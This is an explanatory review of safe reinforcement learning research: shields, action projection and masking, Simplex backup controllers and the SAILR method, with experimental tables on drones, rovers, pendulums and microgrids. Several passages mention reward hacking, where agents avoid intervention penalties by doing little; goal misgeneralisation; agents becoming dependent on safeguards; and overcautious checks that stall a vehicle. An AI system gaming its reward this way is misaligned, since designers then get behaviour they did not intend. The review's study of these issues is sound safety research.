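Designers have not settled on one record. Among the general-purpose replacement and projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, six use the penalised record, five the naive record and two the executed-action record. To compare the records, the researchers trained simulated agents to balance a pendulum upright and to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane, which reduces its state to six numbers and its controls to two.

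For each task, they computed a set of states in which the controller always has an action that keeps the system inside the set, despite disturbances. Before an action takes effect, the software calculates every state the action could lead to and accepts the action only if all of those states are in the set. The researchers tested two main ways of dealing with a rejected action. *Action replacement* substitutes an action chosen independently of the rejected one, here usually a random safe action. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the rejected one.

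The experiments used five variants of common learning algorithms, each trained with ten random seeds. Deep Q-learning (DQN), TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) are off-policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy and accounted for two of the variants, one with continuous controls and one with a fixed set of actions. All agents with a safeguard stayed in the safe set throughout training, while those without one still violated the safety limits after their learning had levelled off.

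On the quadrotor, the penalised record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average across the five variants, under both replacement and projection. It even beat the average of the agents trained without a safeguard. Recording the executed action, alone or with the penalised record, improved the averages under projection but worsened them under replacement.

Test flights of the finished policies, with the safeguard still on, show a lot that these averages hide. The table covers four of the five variants. Each cell gives the mean reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action.

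| Algorithm and safeguard | Naive | Penalised | Executed-action | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (continuous), random replacement | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
| PPO (continuous), projection | −0.31, 47% | −0.33, 44% | −0.44, 68% | −0.39, 57% |
| PPO (menu), random replacement | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
| PPO (menu), projection | −0.34, 46% | −0.24, 2% | −0.44, 74% | −0.35, 16% |
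| TD3, random replacement | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| TD3, projection | −0.25, 26% | −0.22, 26% | −0.21, 28% | −0.21, 28% |
| SAC, random replacement | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |
| SAC, projection | −0.20, 52% | −0.19, 49% | −0.19, 49% | −0.20, 49% |

The choice of record mattered a lot for PPO and very little for TD3 and SAC. With PPO, recording the executed action gave the worst results under both safeguards, so its better average under projection must come from the off-policy algorithms. PPO adjusts the probability of an action according to how well it turned out, assuming the current policy chose it, but a random replacement is often an action the policy would hardly ever choose. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection does less damage on average because it changes the action less.

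Recording only the executed action also gives the agent no training signal against the action it proposed, as in the cliff example. The PPO agents that learned from this record alone needed correction in 68 to 86 per cent of steps.

The intervention rates also give some idea of what each policy would do without its safeguard. The SAC agent with projection and penalties still proposed a rejected action in about half of all steps, and without the projection those actions would reach the drone unchanged. The PPO agent with a menu of actions, random replacement and penalties needed almost no correction. The penalty explains only part of this, because the same agent needed correction in just 2 per cent of steps with the naive record, and one trained without any safeguard committed no violations in its test flights.

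### When the replacement is a good controller

Krasowski and colleagues also tried replacing every rejected action with the output of a failsafe controller, a separate program that can always keep the drone within its limits. With this replacement, the penalty reduced interventions for three of the four algorithms in the table.

| Algorithm with failsafe replacement | Naive | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
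| PPO (continuous) | −0.27, 27% | −0.31, 8% |
| PPO (menu) | −0.34, 41% | −0.19, 1% |
| TD3 | −0.26, 5% | −0.20, 5% |
| SAC | −0.21, 17% | −0.17, 4% |

A likely reason is that the naive record makes an unsafe proposal look like a useful action. When the agent proposes something unsafe, a competent controller takes over and keeps the drone up, but the result is recorded under the agent's proposal. The agent then has no reason to learn to fly safely by itself. A penalty lowers the agent's reward each time the controller has to intervene. For the continuous version of PPO, the penalty reduced interventions by more than two thirds, but the reward also fell slightly, so a lower intervention rate doesn't always mean better performance.

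Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalised record where possible and the executed-action record only with off-policy algorithms. A constant penalty was enough to improve their results, but they warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning. They also warn that the penalty could fail because of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way that the designer did not intend. For example, an agent can avoid penalties by doing very little instead of doing its task safely. Krasowski and colleagues note that an overly cautious safety check could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. A large penalty for interventions would encourage the same behaviour.

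They also warn of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. A drone that hovers in the middle of its safe set is both doing the rewarded task and avoiding penalties, so we can't tell from the training data which of the two it has learned to do. Krasowski and colleagues add that even a correctly defined reward doesn't guarantee a safe policy, and cite 2018 work by Packer and colleagues in which trained agents struggled in states unlike those in their training.

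### Many proposals, one executed action

Under projection, the naive record has a further weakness, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call *action aliasing* and analyse mathematically in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a motor accepts any number as a command and commands up to 2 are safe. Projection turns the proposals 3, 5 and 50 all into 2. The environment returns the same reward and next state each time, so the data contain no sign that 3 was nearly safe and 50 was far off.

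This matters because algorithms for continuous controls don't compare actions one by one, as Q-learning does with a table. TD3 trains a policy network, called the *actor*, and two *critics*, which are networks that estimate action values. The algorithm adjusts the actor so that its proposal moves in the direction in which one critic's estimate rises. By the chain rule, the size of the adjustment is a product:

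change in the actor's weights ∝ (effect of the weights on the proposal) × (slope of the critic at the proposal)

An accurate critic gives the same estimate for all proposals that lead to the same executed action. Its slope across those proposals is zero, so the adjustment is zero too. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*.

We can calculate the effect for the motor by assuming that each episode lasts one step and that an executed command u earns a reward of −(u − 1)², so the best command is 1. The designer can record the reward alone, subtract a constant penalty of 5 for every unsafe proposal, or subtract the squared distance between the proposal and the executed command.

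| Proposal | Executed command | No penalty | Constant penalty | Squared-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | −6 | −10 |

Without a penalty, the value is the same at 4, 5 and 6, so an actor that proposes 5 keeps proposing it. The motor receives the command 2 on every step and never the better command 1. With a penalty equal to the squared distance from 2, the value rises from −10 at 5 to −5 at 4 and −2 at 3, so the actor's proposals move back towards 2. The slope shrinks to zero just above 2, but a network that smooths its value estimates can still move the proposal below 2. There the penalty is zero, and the reward alone moves the proposal to 1.

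The constant penalty ranks every unsafe proposal below the safe ones but leaves the values of 3 and 5 equal, so the slope between them is still zero. The value changes only in a sudden step at the edge of the safe range. A neural network smooths this step, which can help an actor whose proposal is already close to the edge. Markgraf and colleagues report that penalties that grew with the distance often worked better than constant ones in an earlier study by Markgraf and Althoff, and that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors. In a table of values, any negative penalty is enough to rank the two actions, but an algorithm that follows slopes also needs a penalty whose slope leads back to the safe range.

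With two controls, the actor loses only part of its information. The shield moves all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set to the same point, so the slope in that direction is zero. The slope along the edge remains, so the actor can still adjust its proposals in that direction. At a corner of the set, the shield moves a whole wedge of proposals to the same point, which leaves the actor with no slope in any direction.

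### Making the projection part of the policy

A designer can instead treat the projection as the last layer of the policy network. The critic is then trained only on executed actions, as with the executed-action record, and doesn't need to evaluate unsafe proposals. But the chain rule now multiplies the critic's gradient by the derivative of the executed command with respect to the proposal. For a proposal of 5, this derivative is exactly zero, since a slightly different proposal would still give 2. The policy therefore gets no gradient through the critic from that proposal, however inaccurate the critic is. If the projection is treated as part of the environment, an inaccurate critic may leave some slope by accident.

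Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable result, so they differ only in how well the agent learns. With some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), they don't differ in learning either. Both designs produce identical updates in A2C because it uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of states.

A penalty in the reward does not fix the missing factor, because the adjustment still has to pass through the projection. Researchers have therefore added the squared distance between the proposal and its projection to the actor's training objective. This term bypasses the critic and pulls the proposal back to the edge of the safe set. But it covers only the current step and stops pulling at the edge, even if actions further inside would prevent later interventions.

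Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a *penalty critic*, an additional network that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties from the unprojected proposal. The algorithm subtracts the critic's gradient when it updates the actor. The actor is therefore also penalized for actions that are safe now but lead to many interventions later, and its proposals can move into the interior of the safe set.

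### Where the distance penalty helped and where it hurt

The researchers compared these designs on four tasks: keeping a pendulum steady, keeping a quadrotor steady, guiding a point along a short route past obstacles, and controlling a building's energy system to keep the rooms comfortable at a low electricity cost. They used TD3 and A2C, trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. Their main comparison shows only the best weight for each method, so a designer who has to guess the weight may do worse.

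Without any penalty, TD3 learned better on three of the tasks when the projection was part of the environment. When it was part of the policy, several training runs never converged. The two designs performed about equally on the pendulum. These results fit the theory, since the missing factor affects every update that passes through the policy's projection layer, while a flat critic has its full harmful effect only if it is accurate.

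The distance term and the penalty critic both improved the second design on all four tasks and reduced its convergence problems. On every task, at least one of the two matched or beat TD3 with the projection in the environment and a distance penalty in the reward. But they took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because the software must calculate how each projection responds to a change in the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer projection layers, such as one that Grontas and colleagues presented in 2026, to shorten the computing time.

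For A2C, the distance penalty clearly improved the results on the pendulum and the quadrotor, slightly improved them in the building, and made them slightly worse on the route-finding task. The steady state of the pendulum and the quadrotor lies well inside the safe set, so the penalty and the task favour similar actions. The shortest route past an obstacle runs along the edge of the safe set. A2C varies its actions at random, and at the edge many of these variations are unsafe and incur a penalty. This probably pushes the policy towards a wider detour than safety requires, since the projection would have corrected the unsafe actions anyway.

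Even on a task that suits the penalty, the weight can be too large. On the pendulum task, higher weights in the reward sometimes reduced performance considerably, while the separate distance term worked well with all of those weights.

### Masking leaves nothing to penalise

A preemptive shield avoids all these choices because the agent never proposes an unsafe action. Machine-learning researchers call this *action masking*. If a policy network gives the shortcut at the cliff a probability of 0.6, the detour 0.3 and waiting 0.1, the mask sets the shortcut's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. In Q-learning, the mask also restricts the maximum over the next state's actions to the safe ones. In the cliff example, the estimate for the previous state then settles at 7.29, instead of being raised to 9 by the shortcut's initial value of 10.

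Masking works best when there are few enough actions for the software to check each one. For continuous controls, Krasowski and colleagues devised a mask that rescales the range of commands to fit inside the safe range. It requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so it often excludes safe actions. The mask worked well on the pendulum, but the quadrotor results were mixed. In the test flights, TD3 scored −0.16 with the mask, better than with any of the ways of recording a replaced action, while the continuous version of PPO scored only −0.43.

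When a mask gives the agent a menu of allowed actions, the agent executes the action it proposes, so the naive and executed-action records are identical and there is no blocked action to penalize. Some designers instead penalize the agent according to how much the mask has reduced its choice of actions. This discourages the agent from entering states where few actions are safe, but gives it no information about which actions the mask has removed. Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing whether agents would learn better with that information.

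Without it, the agent learns nothing about the masked actions. In a table of action values, the shortcut keeps its initial value while the mask is on. If the programmer set that value to 10 and removed the mask after training, the robot would choose the shortcut over the detour, which is valued at 8.1, and walk over the edge on its first visit.

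## Backup controllers that simulate the rejected action

The records described so far either leave out the blocked action or pair it with an outcome it didn't cause. If the designer has a model of how the system moves, software can instead calculate where the blocked action would have led and store that outcome. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a safeguard that does this.

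Phan and colleagues extend the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to run complicated controllers on machines that must not fail. An *advanced controller* normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. A simpler *backup controller* performs less well but has been proved safe, and a decision module switches to it when the advanced controller proposes a dangerous action. In the traditional version, the backup then stays in control forever and nobody corrects the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues use a neural network as the advanced controller, return control to it once the danger has passed, and retrain it on the actions that caused the switch.

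### Braking distance as a switching test

A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A state can therefore be unrecoverable merely because the backup is weak, and a vehicle with better brakes has more recoverable states. The shield for the water tank, by contrast, treated a state as lost only if no controller could be sure of avoiding a violation.

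The decision module accepts a proposed action only if the action cannot lead to an unsafe state during the next control period and the system will still be in a recoverable state when the period ends. As long as the system starts in a recoverable state, the backup controller can therefore always take over in time.

One of the test systems is a ground rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. For a vehicle whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can, the test is a calculation of braking distance. A rover with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop. If the network proposes an acceleration u for a control period of length T, and an obstacle lies straight ahead, the proposal is safe only if

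distance to the obstacle > vT + ½uT² + (v + uT)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the distance the rover covers during the control period, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose a rover drives at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and checks its actions every 0.1 seconds, with an obstacle 0.40 m ahead. If it keeps its speed until the next check, it covers 0.10 m and then needs 0.25 m to stop, which leaves 0.05 m to spare. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, it covers 0.11 m, reaches 1.2 m/s and then needs 0.36 m to stop, for a total of 0.47 m. The decision module therefore rejects the acceleration, and the backup controller brakes.

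### The record of a simulated step

While the real rover brakes, the software simulates one step of the rejected action and stores the result as a virtual transition:

(s, b, p, ŝ′)

Here s is the real state, b is the network's proposal, p is a large negative reward and ŝ′ is the simulated next state. In the example, s is a speed of 1 m/s with 0.40 m of free space, b is the acceleration, and ŝ′ is a speed of 1.2 m/s with 0.29 m of free space. The rover hasn't hit anything in ŝ′, so the simulation alone gives no reason for a penalty. The designer has to assign the penalty because the rover can no longer stop in time.

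Using the simulated state also creates a problem that the penalised record doesn't have. The Q-learning target for the blocked action is p + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′), which includes the agent's estimate of the reward it could get from ŝ′ onwards. Because the safeguard keeps the system out of unrecoverable states, no real transition starts in one, and nothing corrects that estimate.

At the cliff edge from the worked example, the shortcut's simulated next state is in mid-air. If the programmer started all estimates at 10 and this state keeps its initial estimate, a penalty of −5 gives the shortcut a value of −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, which is below the detour's 8.1. A penalty of −0.5 gives it 8.5, so the robot keeps proposing to walk over the edge. With the penalised record, any negative penalty would have been enough. A neural network doesn't keep an initial value in this way, but its estimate may also be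 too high because it has to extrapolate from nearby recoverable states, where driving earned ordinary rewards.

The designer can solve this by making the penalty so large that the estimate hardly matters, or by ending the episode at the simulated state, which turns the record into a terminal penalty record. Continuing the simulation until the accident happens would also give the agent information about what follows, but it needs a model that stays accurate for many steps.

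### A pendulum comparison with two differences

Phan and colleagues used an inverted pendulum, a pole the controller must balance upright, to compare two ways of training with a safeguard. The data contained only the replacement actions in one, as in the executed-action record, and the unrecoverable proposals with a reward meant to discourage them in the other. They trained policies with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method and the predecessor of TD3, and TRPO, an on-policy method from which PPO developed.

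With either algorithm, the policy trained only on replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while the policy trained with penalised proposals did so in none of its 1,000.

The two groups differed both in whether the data included the unsafe proposal and in whether the episode continued after it. In the penalised training runs, an unrecoverable proposal also ended the episode. The paper's appendix gives the reward for such a proposal as 0, not as a negative number. A reward of 0 can still deter the agent if balancing earns a positive reward, because when the episode ends early the agent loses everything it would have earned later. This is the terminal penalty record with p = 0, which also worked at the cliff edge. The experiment doesn't show how a policy would have turned out if the designers had penalised the proposal and let the episode continue.

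The TRPO policy's total failure fits what Krasowski and colleagues found on the quadrotor with PPO, another on-policy method. DDPG is off-policy, but it still got no signal discouraging the action it proposed.

### Retraining a rover and an artificial pancreas

The researchers also tested whether retraining on simulated records could repair an already trained network. For the rover, they used DDPG and a penalty of −20,000. Before retraining, the network triggered the switch to the backup controller in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After 71,000 updates, it did so in 8.

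The other system was an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and gives insulin to a person with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a dangerous level, and injected insulin cannot be removed. The original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 updates it did so in none of them.

The number of updates probably differed so much because the controllers made different kinds of mistakes. A controller that goes wrong in every run produces examples constantly, and a small general change, such as lower doses, may correct all of them. The rover's network was already right in nine runs out of ten, and its remaining mistakes came from rarer situations that each needed their own correction. Eight runs in 1,000 is a large improvement, but without a backup controller the rover could still crash in one run out of 125.

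All of these tests ran in the simulated systems that the networks had trained in, with the same dynamics and the same switching test. The virtual transitions were also unusually accurate, because the "real" system was itself a simulation and the software could calculate the outcome of a rejected action almost exactly. The tests didn't measure how a network would behave on a real rover whose wheels slip, or with a patient whose body responds differently to insulin. Even under unchanged conditions, a network with a small failure rate could complete 1,000 runs without failing.

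### Simulated proposals or real backup actions on a microgrid

Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller, two of the architecture's designers, later applied it to a microgrid, a small power network with its own energy sources. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues used DDPG to train a neural network to control the voltage of a solar installation, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The controller acted every 3.2 milliseconds.

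No simple formula like the braking distance exists for such a system, so the researchers computed a *barrier certificate*, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the backup controller is in charge. Every state with a positive h is therefore recoverable. The decision module predicts h one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches to the backup controller if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state gets so close to the model's limits that the error bound might no longer hold.

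Damare and colleagues measured how cautious this test was by using a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the switch came after 127.4 steps, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps. A penalty based on this test therefore fell mostly on actions that were close to causing a violation.

An action that triggered the switch earned −1,000. A voltage very close to the target earned +100 per step, and elsewhere the reward fell with the square of the deviation. When the network triggered the switch during operation, the software penalised that action and began to retrain the network while the backup controller ran the system. The researchers compared two kinds of records for this period:

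- **Off-policy retraining** stored the backup controller's real actions and their real outcomes.
- **Shadow-mode retraining** asked the network at every step what it would have done, simulated that action for one step and stored the simulated outcome.

Damare and colleagues report similar benefits from both methods and prefer using the real actions, which requires no simulation or model of the system. This suggests that designers can often do without simulated records. It doesn't contradict the pendulum result, because both methods included the triggering action and its penalty in the data, whereas the policies that failed in the pendulum comparison had never received a penalty.

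In both the original work and the microgrid study, the researchers kept the data from the network's initial training and let new records gradually replace it, which made the policy change more steadily. This should also slow the forgetting that affected the Atari agents, although the old examples still disappear eventually.

The trained microgrid network never triggered the switch to the backup controller in 100 runs with each of three combinations of power sources. Damare and colleagues then used an algorithm that searches for small changes to the state that make the network propose a rejected action. Its success rate was at most 0.008 per cent, but it did find such states, and the backup controller had to take over. The penalties had therefore not stopped the network from proposing dangerous actions in some states very similar to ones it handled safely.

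The researchers also started the network in states outside its training range. With the solar installation alone, it steadied the voltage in all 100 runs, but took 109 milliseconds on average instead of 68. This is encouraging for unfamiliar states, but the main reward trained the network to steady the voltage, so the penalty may have contributed little.

### Testing 880 agents with the safeguard on and off

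Counting rejected proposals is an indirect way to judge how a policy would behave alone. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured this directly by switching the safeguard off. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes, and *run-time assurance* is the engineering term for a safeguard that monitors a running system and changes unsafe commands. The researchers trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, safeguard and record. They tested each finished policy 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it.

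The experiments used three simulated tasks. One was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. The researchers added 5 to the reward for each step to make most rewards positive, so that agents would not gain by ending the episode early. In the other two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m from another and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. It also had to obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer.

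The researchers tested four safeguards on the docking tasks. *Simplex* safeguards hand control to a backup controller, as in the neural version. *Filters* make the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe, much like action projection. Each kind had an *explicit* version, which uses a precomputed set of safe states, and an *implicit* version, which simulates the backup controller's path at every step to check that it stays safe. On the pendulum, they tested only an implicit simplex safeguard.

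The agents learned with PPO (on-policy) or SAC (off-policy) and with five configurations:

1. No safeguard and no penalty.
2. No safeguard, with a penalty for each violation that happened.
3. A safeguard and the naive record.
4. A safeguard and the penalised record.
5. A safeguard and the executed-action record.

On the pendulum, the agents hardly depended on the safeguard. PPO agents with the naive or penalised record never needed it in their final tests and balanced equally well without it. SAC agents with the penalised record never needed it either. Only one of the 1,000 unprotected runs by SAC agents with the naive record seems to have ended early, judging by the average run length.

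The executed-action record gave opposite results for the two algorithms. PPO agents trained with it needed about 28 interventions per run and, without the safeguard, let the pendulum fall after 65 steps on average. SAC agents needed only three interventions in 1,000 runs and never let it fall without the safeguard. DDPG is off-policy like SAC, but the DDPG policy that Phan and colleagues trained on replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every run. As at the cliff edge, the data contained no information about the blocked action, and SAC's network happened to generalize correctly from other actions.

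### Agents that came to depend on the safeguard

Docking was harder. The table gives the share of PPO test runs that ended in a successful docking.

| Task and safeguard | Naive, on | Naive, off | Penalised, on | Penalised, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| 2D, explicit filter | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| 2D, implicit filter | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |
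| 3D, explicit simplex | 60% | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 3D, explicit filter | 68% | 54% | 89% | 89% |
| 3D, implicit filter | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent *dependent* if its reward and success rate drop significantly once the safeguard is off. They found that agents sometimes become dependent, more often with PPO than with SAC and less often with a penalty. In the affected groups, not all ten agents became dependent. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safeguard always carries this risk and that the outcome depends partly on the random seed.

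The success rate understates the problem, because a run counts as a success even if the spacecraft broke the speed limit on the way. Violations are a better measure of whether an agent has learned to be safe. In the first row, the agents trained on the naive record docked almost as often without the safeguard as with it, but in an unprotected run of 230 steps, they were in violation for 155. Agents trained on the penalised record were in violation for about one.

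The safeguard in the last row changed the agent's command at practically every step, whichever record the researchers used, and the agents learned no useful behaviour. Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no safeguard docked in 80 per cent of runs when they flew without one and in 3 per cent when this one was on.

PPO agents trained with the executed-action record never docked without a safeguard and docked in at most 3 per cent of runs with one. In seven of the eight groups, their runs without a safeguard ended after 14 to 28 steps on average. SAC agents rarely docked under any configuration. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind, so the docking tests are weak evidence of whether SAC agents can succeed without a safeguard, though the SAC agents' violations are still informative.

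Overall, the researchers rank training without a safeguard but with a penalty for real violations as the most effective configuration. If the agent has to stay safe during training, they recommend the penalised record. The ranking is not very precise. Agents in the second configuration trained without a safeguard, so their results shouldn't depend on which safeguard the researchers were testing. Yet their success rate without a safeguard varied from 68 to 93 per cent across the four sets of 2D runs.

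### Why the same penalty worked in some cases and not in others

In theory, a penalty should completely prevent the agent from depending on the safeguard. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that an optimal policy never proposes an action that the safeguard would correct, because the agent could get the same result without the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself. In this method, the penalty grows with the size of the correction.

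Hamilton and colleagues used a constant penalty, and several of their agents were clearly not optimal in this sense. The following table covers the simplex safeguards. It gives the return with the safeguard on for agents trained on the naive record, and the average number of violations per run with the safeguard off for agents trained on each record.

| Algorithm, task and safeguard | Return (naive, on) | Violations (naive, off) | Violations (penalised, off) |
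|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2D, explicit | −22.5 | 155 | 1 |
| PPO, 2D, implicit | 2.0 | 148 | 148 |
| PPO, 3D, explicit | −24.5 | 134 | 1 |
| PPO, 3D, implicit | −33.3 | 152 | 1 |
| SAC, 2D, explicit | −14.6 | 398 | 59 |
| SAC, 2D, implicit | 0.5 | 357 | 341 |
| SAC, 3D, explicit | −56.3 | 479 | 36 |
| SAC, 3D, implicit | −56.7 | 489 | 26 |

The penalised record cut the violations by at least 85 per cent in six cases and had almost no effect in the two with an implicit safeguard in 2D. This difference may be due to chance, but the returns suggest another explanation. Each intervention was penalised by 0.001 and each step above the maximum speed by at least 0.1, and the test returns include both penalties. In the first row, the agents needed 242 interventions per run, which lowered the return by only 0.24 and can't explain a return of −22.5. The rest of the loss matches the penalty for speeding,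 so this safeguard evidently let the spacecraft exceed the limit before correcting it. The same is true of the other five cases with very low returns.

If the training rewards worked in the same way, the penalised agents in these six cases received the large penalty whenever the safeguard acted late. In the two 2D implicit cases, the safeguard acted early enough to prevent the speeding, so the agents received only the −0.001 penalty. They continued to rely on the safeguard. Because of the discount factor, docking one step earlier was worth about 0.01 to a PPO agent close to the goal. A network's ordinary error can easily obscure a difference of 0.001.

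The filters gave a similar result in 2D. PPO agents with the penalised record learned to avoid the large speeding penalty while the filter was on, but the filter still intervened about 200 times per run. Without it, the agents committed more than 150 violations.

Hamilton and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work. The difference in penalties also affects their judgement that a good reward matters more for training than a safeguard, because agents without a safeguard received the full penalty for every step of speeding, while some agents with a safeguard received a hundredth of it.

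### The configuration left for later

The study describes a sixth configuration, based on the work of Phan and colleagues, but doesn't test it. When the safeguard intervenes, the software would store one record of the backup controller's action with its real outcome, and another of the agent's proposal with an estimated reward and next state. Phan and colleagues had used simulated records to retrain finished networks, and Hamilton and colleagues expected the method could also train an agent from scratch, with better results after fewer steps. An implicit safeguard already simulates the proposal to check it, so the estimates would take little extra computing time.

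They left it out because it worked only with off-policy algorithms, and they were still trying to extend it to on-policy ones. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, needs an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average, and it normally calculates this from the steps that follow in the same run. No steps follow a simulated action, because the real run continues from the state the backup controller reached.

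The estimated reward could correct the imbalance between the penalties. If the simulation showed that the proposed command would have broken the speed limit, the record would contain the full penalty for speeding, even though the safeguard prevented it. But a one-step simulation can detect a violation only if it would have happened within that step. The rover in the earlier example was still 0.29 m from the obstacle after its simulated step, so the estimated reward would not have reflected the coming crash, and the designer would still have had to assign a penalty.

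Nobody appears to have published a test of this configuration against the other five. The dissertation by the study's lead author, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022), includes the configuration in the same list and proposes continuing the ablation study as future work. The closest available evidence is the microgrid comparison that Damare and colleagues released earlier that year. It covered only one off-policy algorithm, and the decision module remained active to guard the system.

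## A proof about the policy once intervention is switched off

To find out which agents depended on the safeguard, Hamilton and colleagues had to switch it off and count violations. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a limit on how often a policy can fail without its safeguard. Their method, SAILR, trains the agent on terminal penalty records, in which a blocked action ends the episode with a penalty. It works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof depends on several conditions, some of which are very hard to check for a neural network.

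### How the proof counts failures

The designer marks some states as unsafe, such as those in which a robot has fallen over. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and earns no further reward. In all other states, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99 the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The proof also discounts failures, so late ones hardly count. Its failure probability is the chance that the agent fails before a run ends, when the run has a fixed chance of ending at every step. If that chance is 1 per cent, a run lasts about 100 steps on average, and a policy that always fails at step 460 has a failure probability of about 0.01. If a robot has to work for thousands of steps, the designer needs a discount factor much closer to 1, which weakens the other parts of the guarantee.

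### A rule that compares two risks

SAILR needs a *backup policy*, written μ, that can take over from the agent. The backup policy must be unlikely to fail from the states in which episodes start, but it doesn't have to earn any reward or be safe everywhere.

The safeguard also needs an estimate of risk. Q̄(s, a) is the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on. Q̄(s, μ) is the estimate if the backup policy takes over immediately. The difference between the two is the *advantage* of the action:

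Ā(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ)

A high advantage here means additional risk, although in reinforcement learning it is usually good. The safeguard blocks an action if its advantage exceeds a threshold η.

Suppose η is 0.02 and a walking robot proposes to jump. On level ground, the backup policy has a failure risk of 0.01, and the jump would raise it to 0.05. The advantage is 0.04, which is above η, so the safeguard blocks the jump. Later the robot slips on a steep slope, where the backup policy has a failure risk of 0.90. The robot proposes to lean against a wall, which would lower the risk to 0.85. The advantage is −0.05, which is below η, so the safeguard allows it.

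A rule that blocked every action with a total risk above 0.03 would block both proposals. On the slope, it would hand control to a backup policy that almost always fails there. Wagener and colleagues criticise several earlier safeguards for being too cautious in this way.

### The problem that the learner solves

When the safeguard blocks an action, the backup policy takes over in the real environment and steers the agent to safety. In the training data, however, the blocked action receives a reward of −1 and leads to an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0.

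The agent therefore learns to solve a *surrogate problem*, which is identical to the real one except that every action the safeguard would block leads to the absorbing state. The software can produce the data without simulation. It runs the agent with the safeguard on, keeps all the steps before the first intervention, and adds the penalised proposal as the last step. It can use the backup policy's steps to improve the risk estimate, but it doesn't give them to the learner as the agent's own experience.

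In SAILR, the agent's own policy chose every action in the data, so the method suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO. PPO performed badly when Krasowski et al. and Hamilton et al. trained it on records of executed actions.

No reward in the real problem is negative, so a penalty of −1 is lower than any return the agent could otherwise get. In the earlier example of the long walk home, where the agent lost a point for each step, the designer would first have to shift the rewards so that none is negative.

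### Two limits and what they allow

The simplest version of the guarantee assumes that the risk estimate is exact and the threshold is zero. It also assumes that the learned policy is near-optimal in the surrogate problem, with a return at most ε below the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove two limits for this policy in the real environment without a safeguard:

failure probability ≤ failure probability of the backup policy + ε

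loss of return ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × P + ε

The designer can measure the loss of return against any comparison policy, such as the best acceptably safe policy. P is the probability, discounted in the same way as failures, that the safeguard would intervene if the comparison policy were running.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the backup policy fails with a probability of 0.01, and ε is 0.05. The learned policy then fails with a probability of at most 0.06. If the safeguard would stop the comparison policy with a probability of 0.01, the learned policy may earn up to 200 × 0.01 = 2 points less than that policy, plus the 0.05 from ε. The proof gives a smaller factor, (2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 101 instead of 200 and reduces the 2 points to about 1. More training can't recover these points, because the safeguard keeps the agent away from some profitable routes. Only a less restrictive safeguard can.

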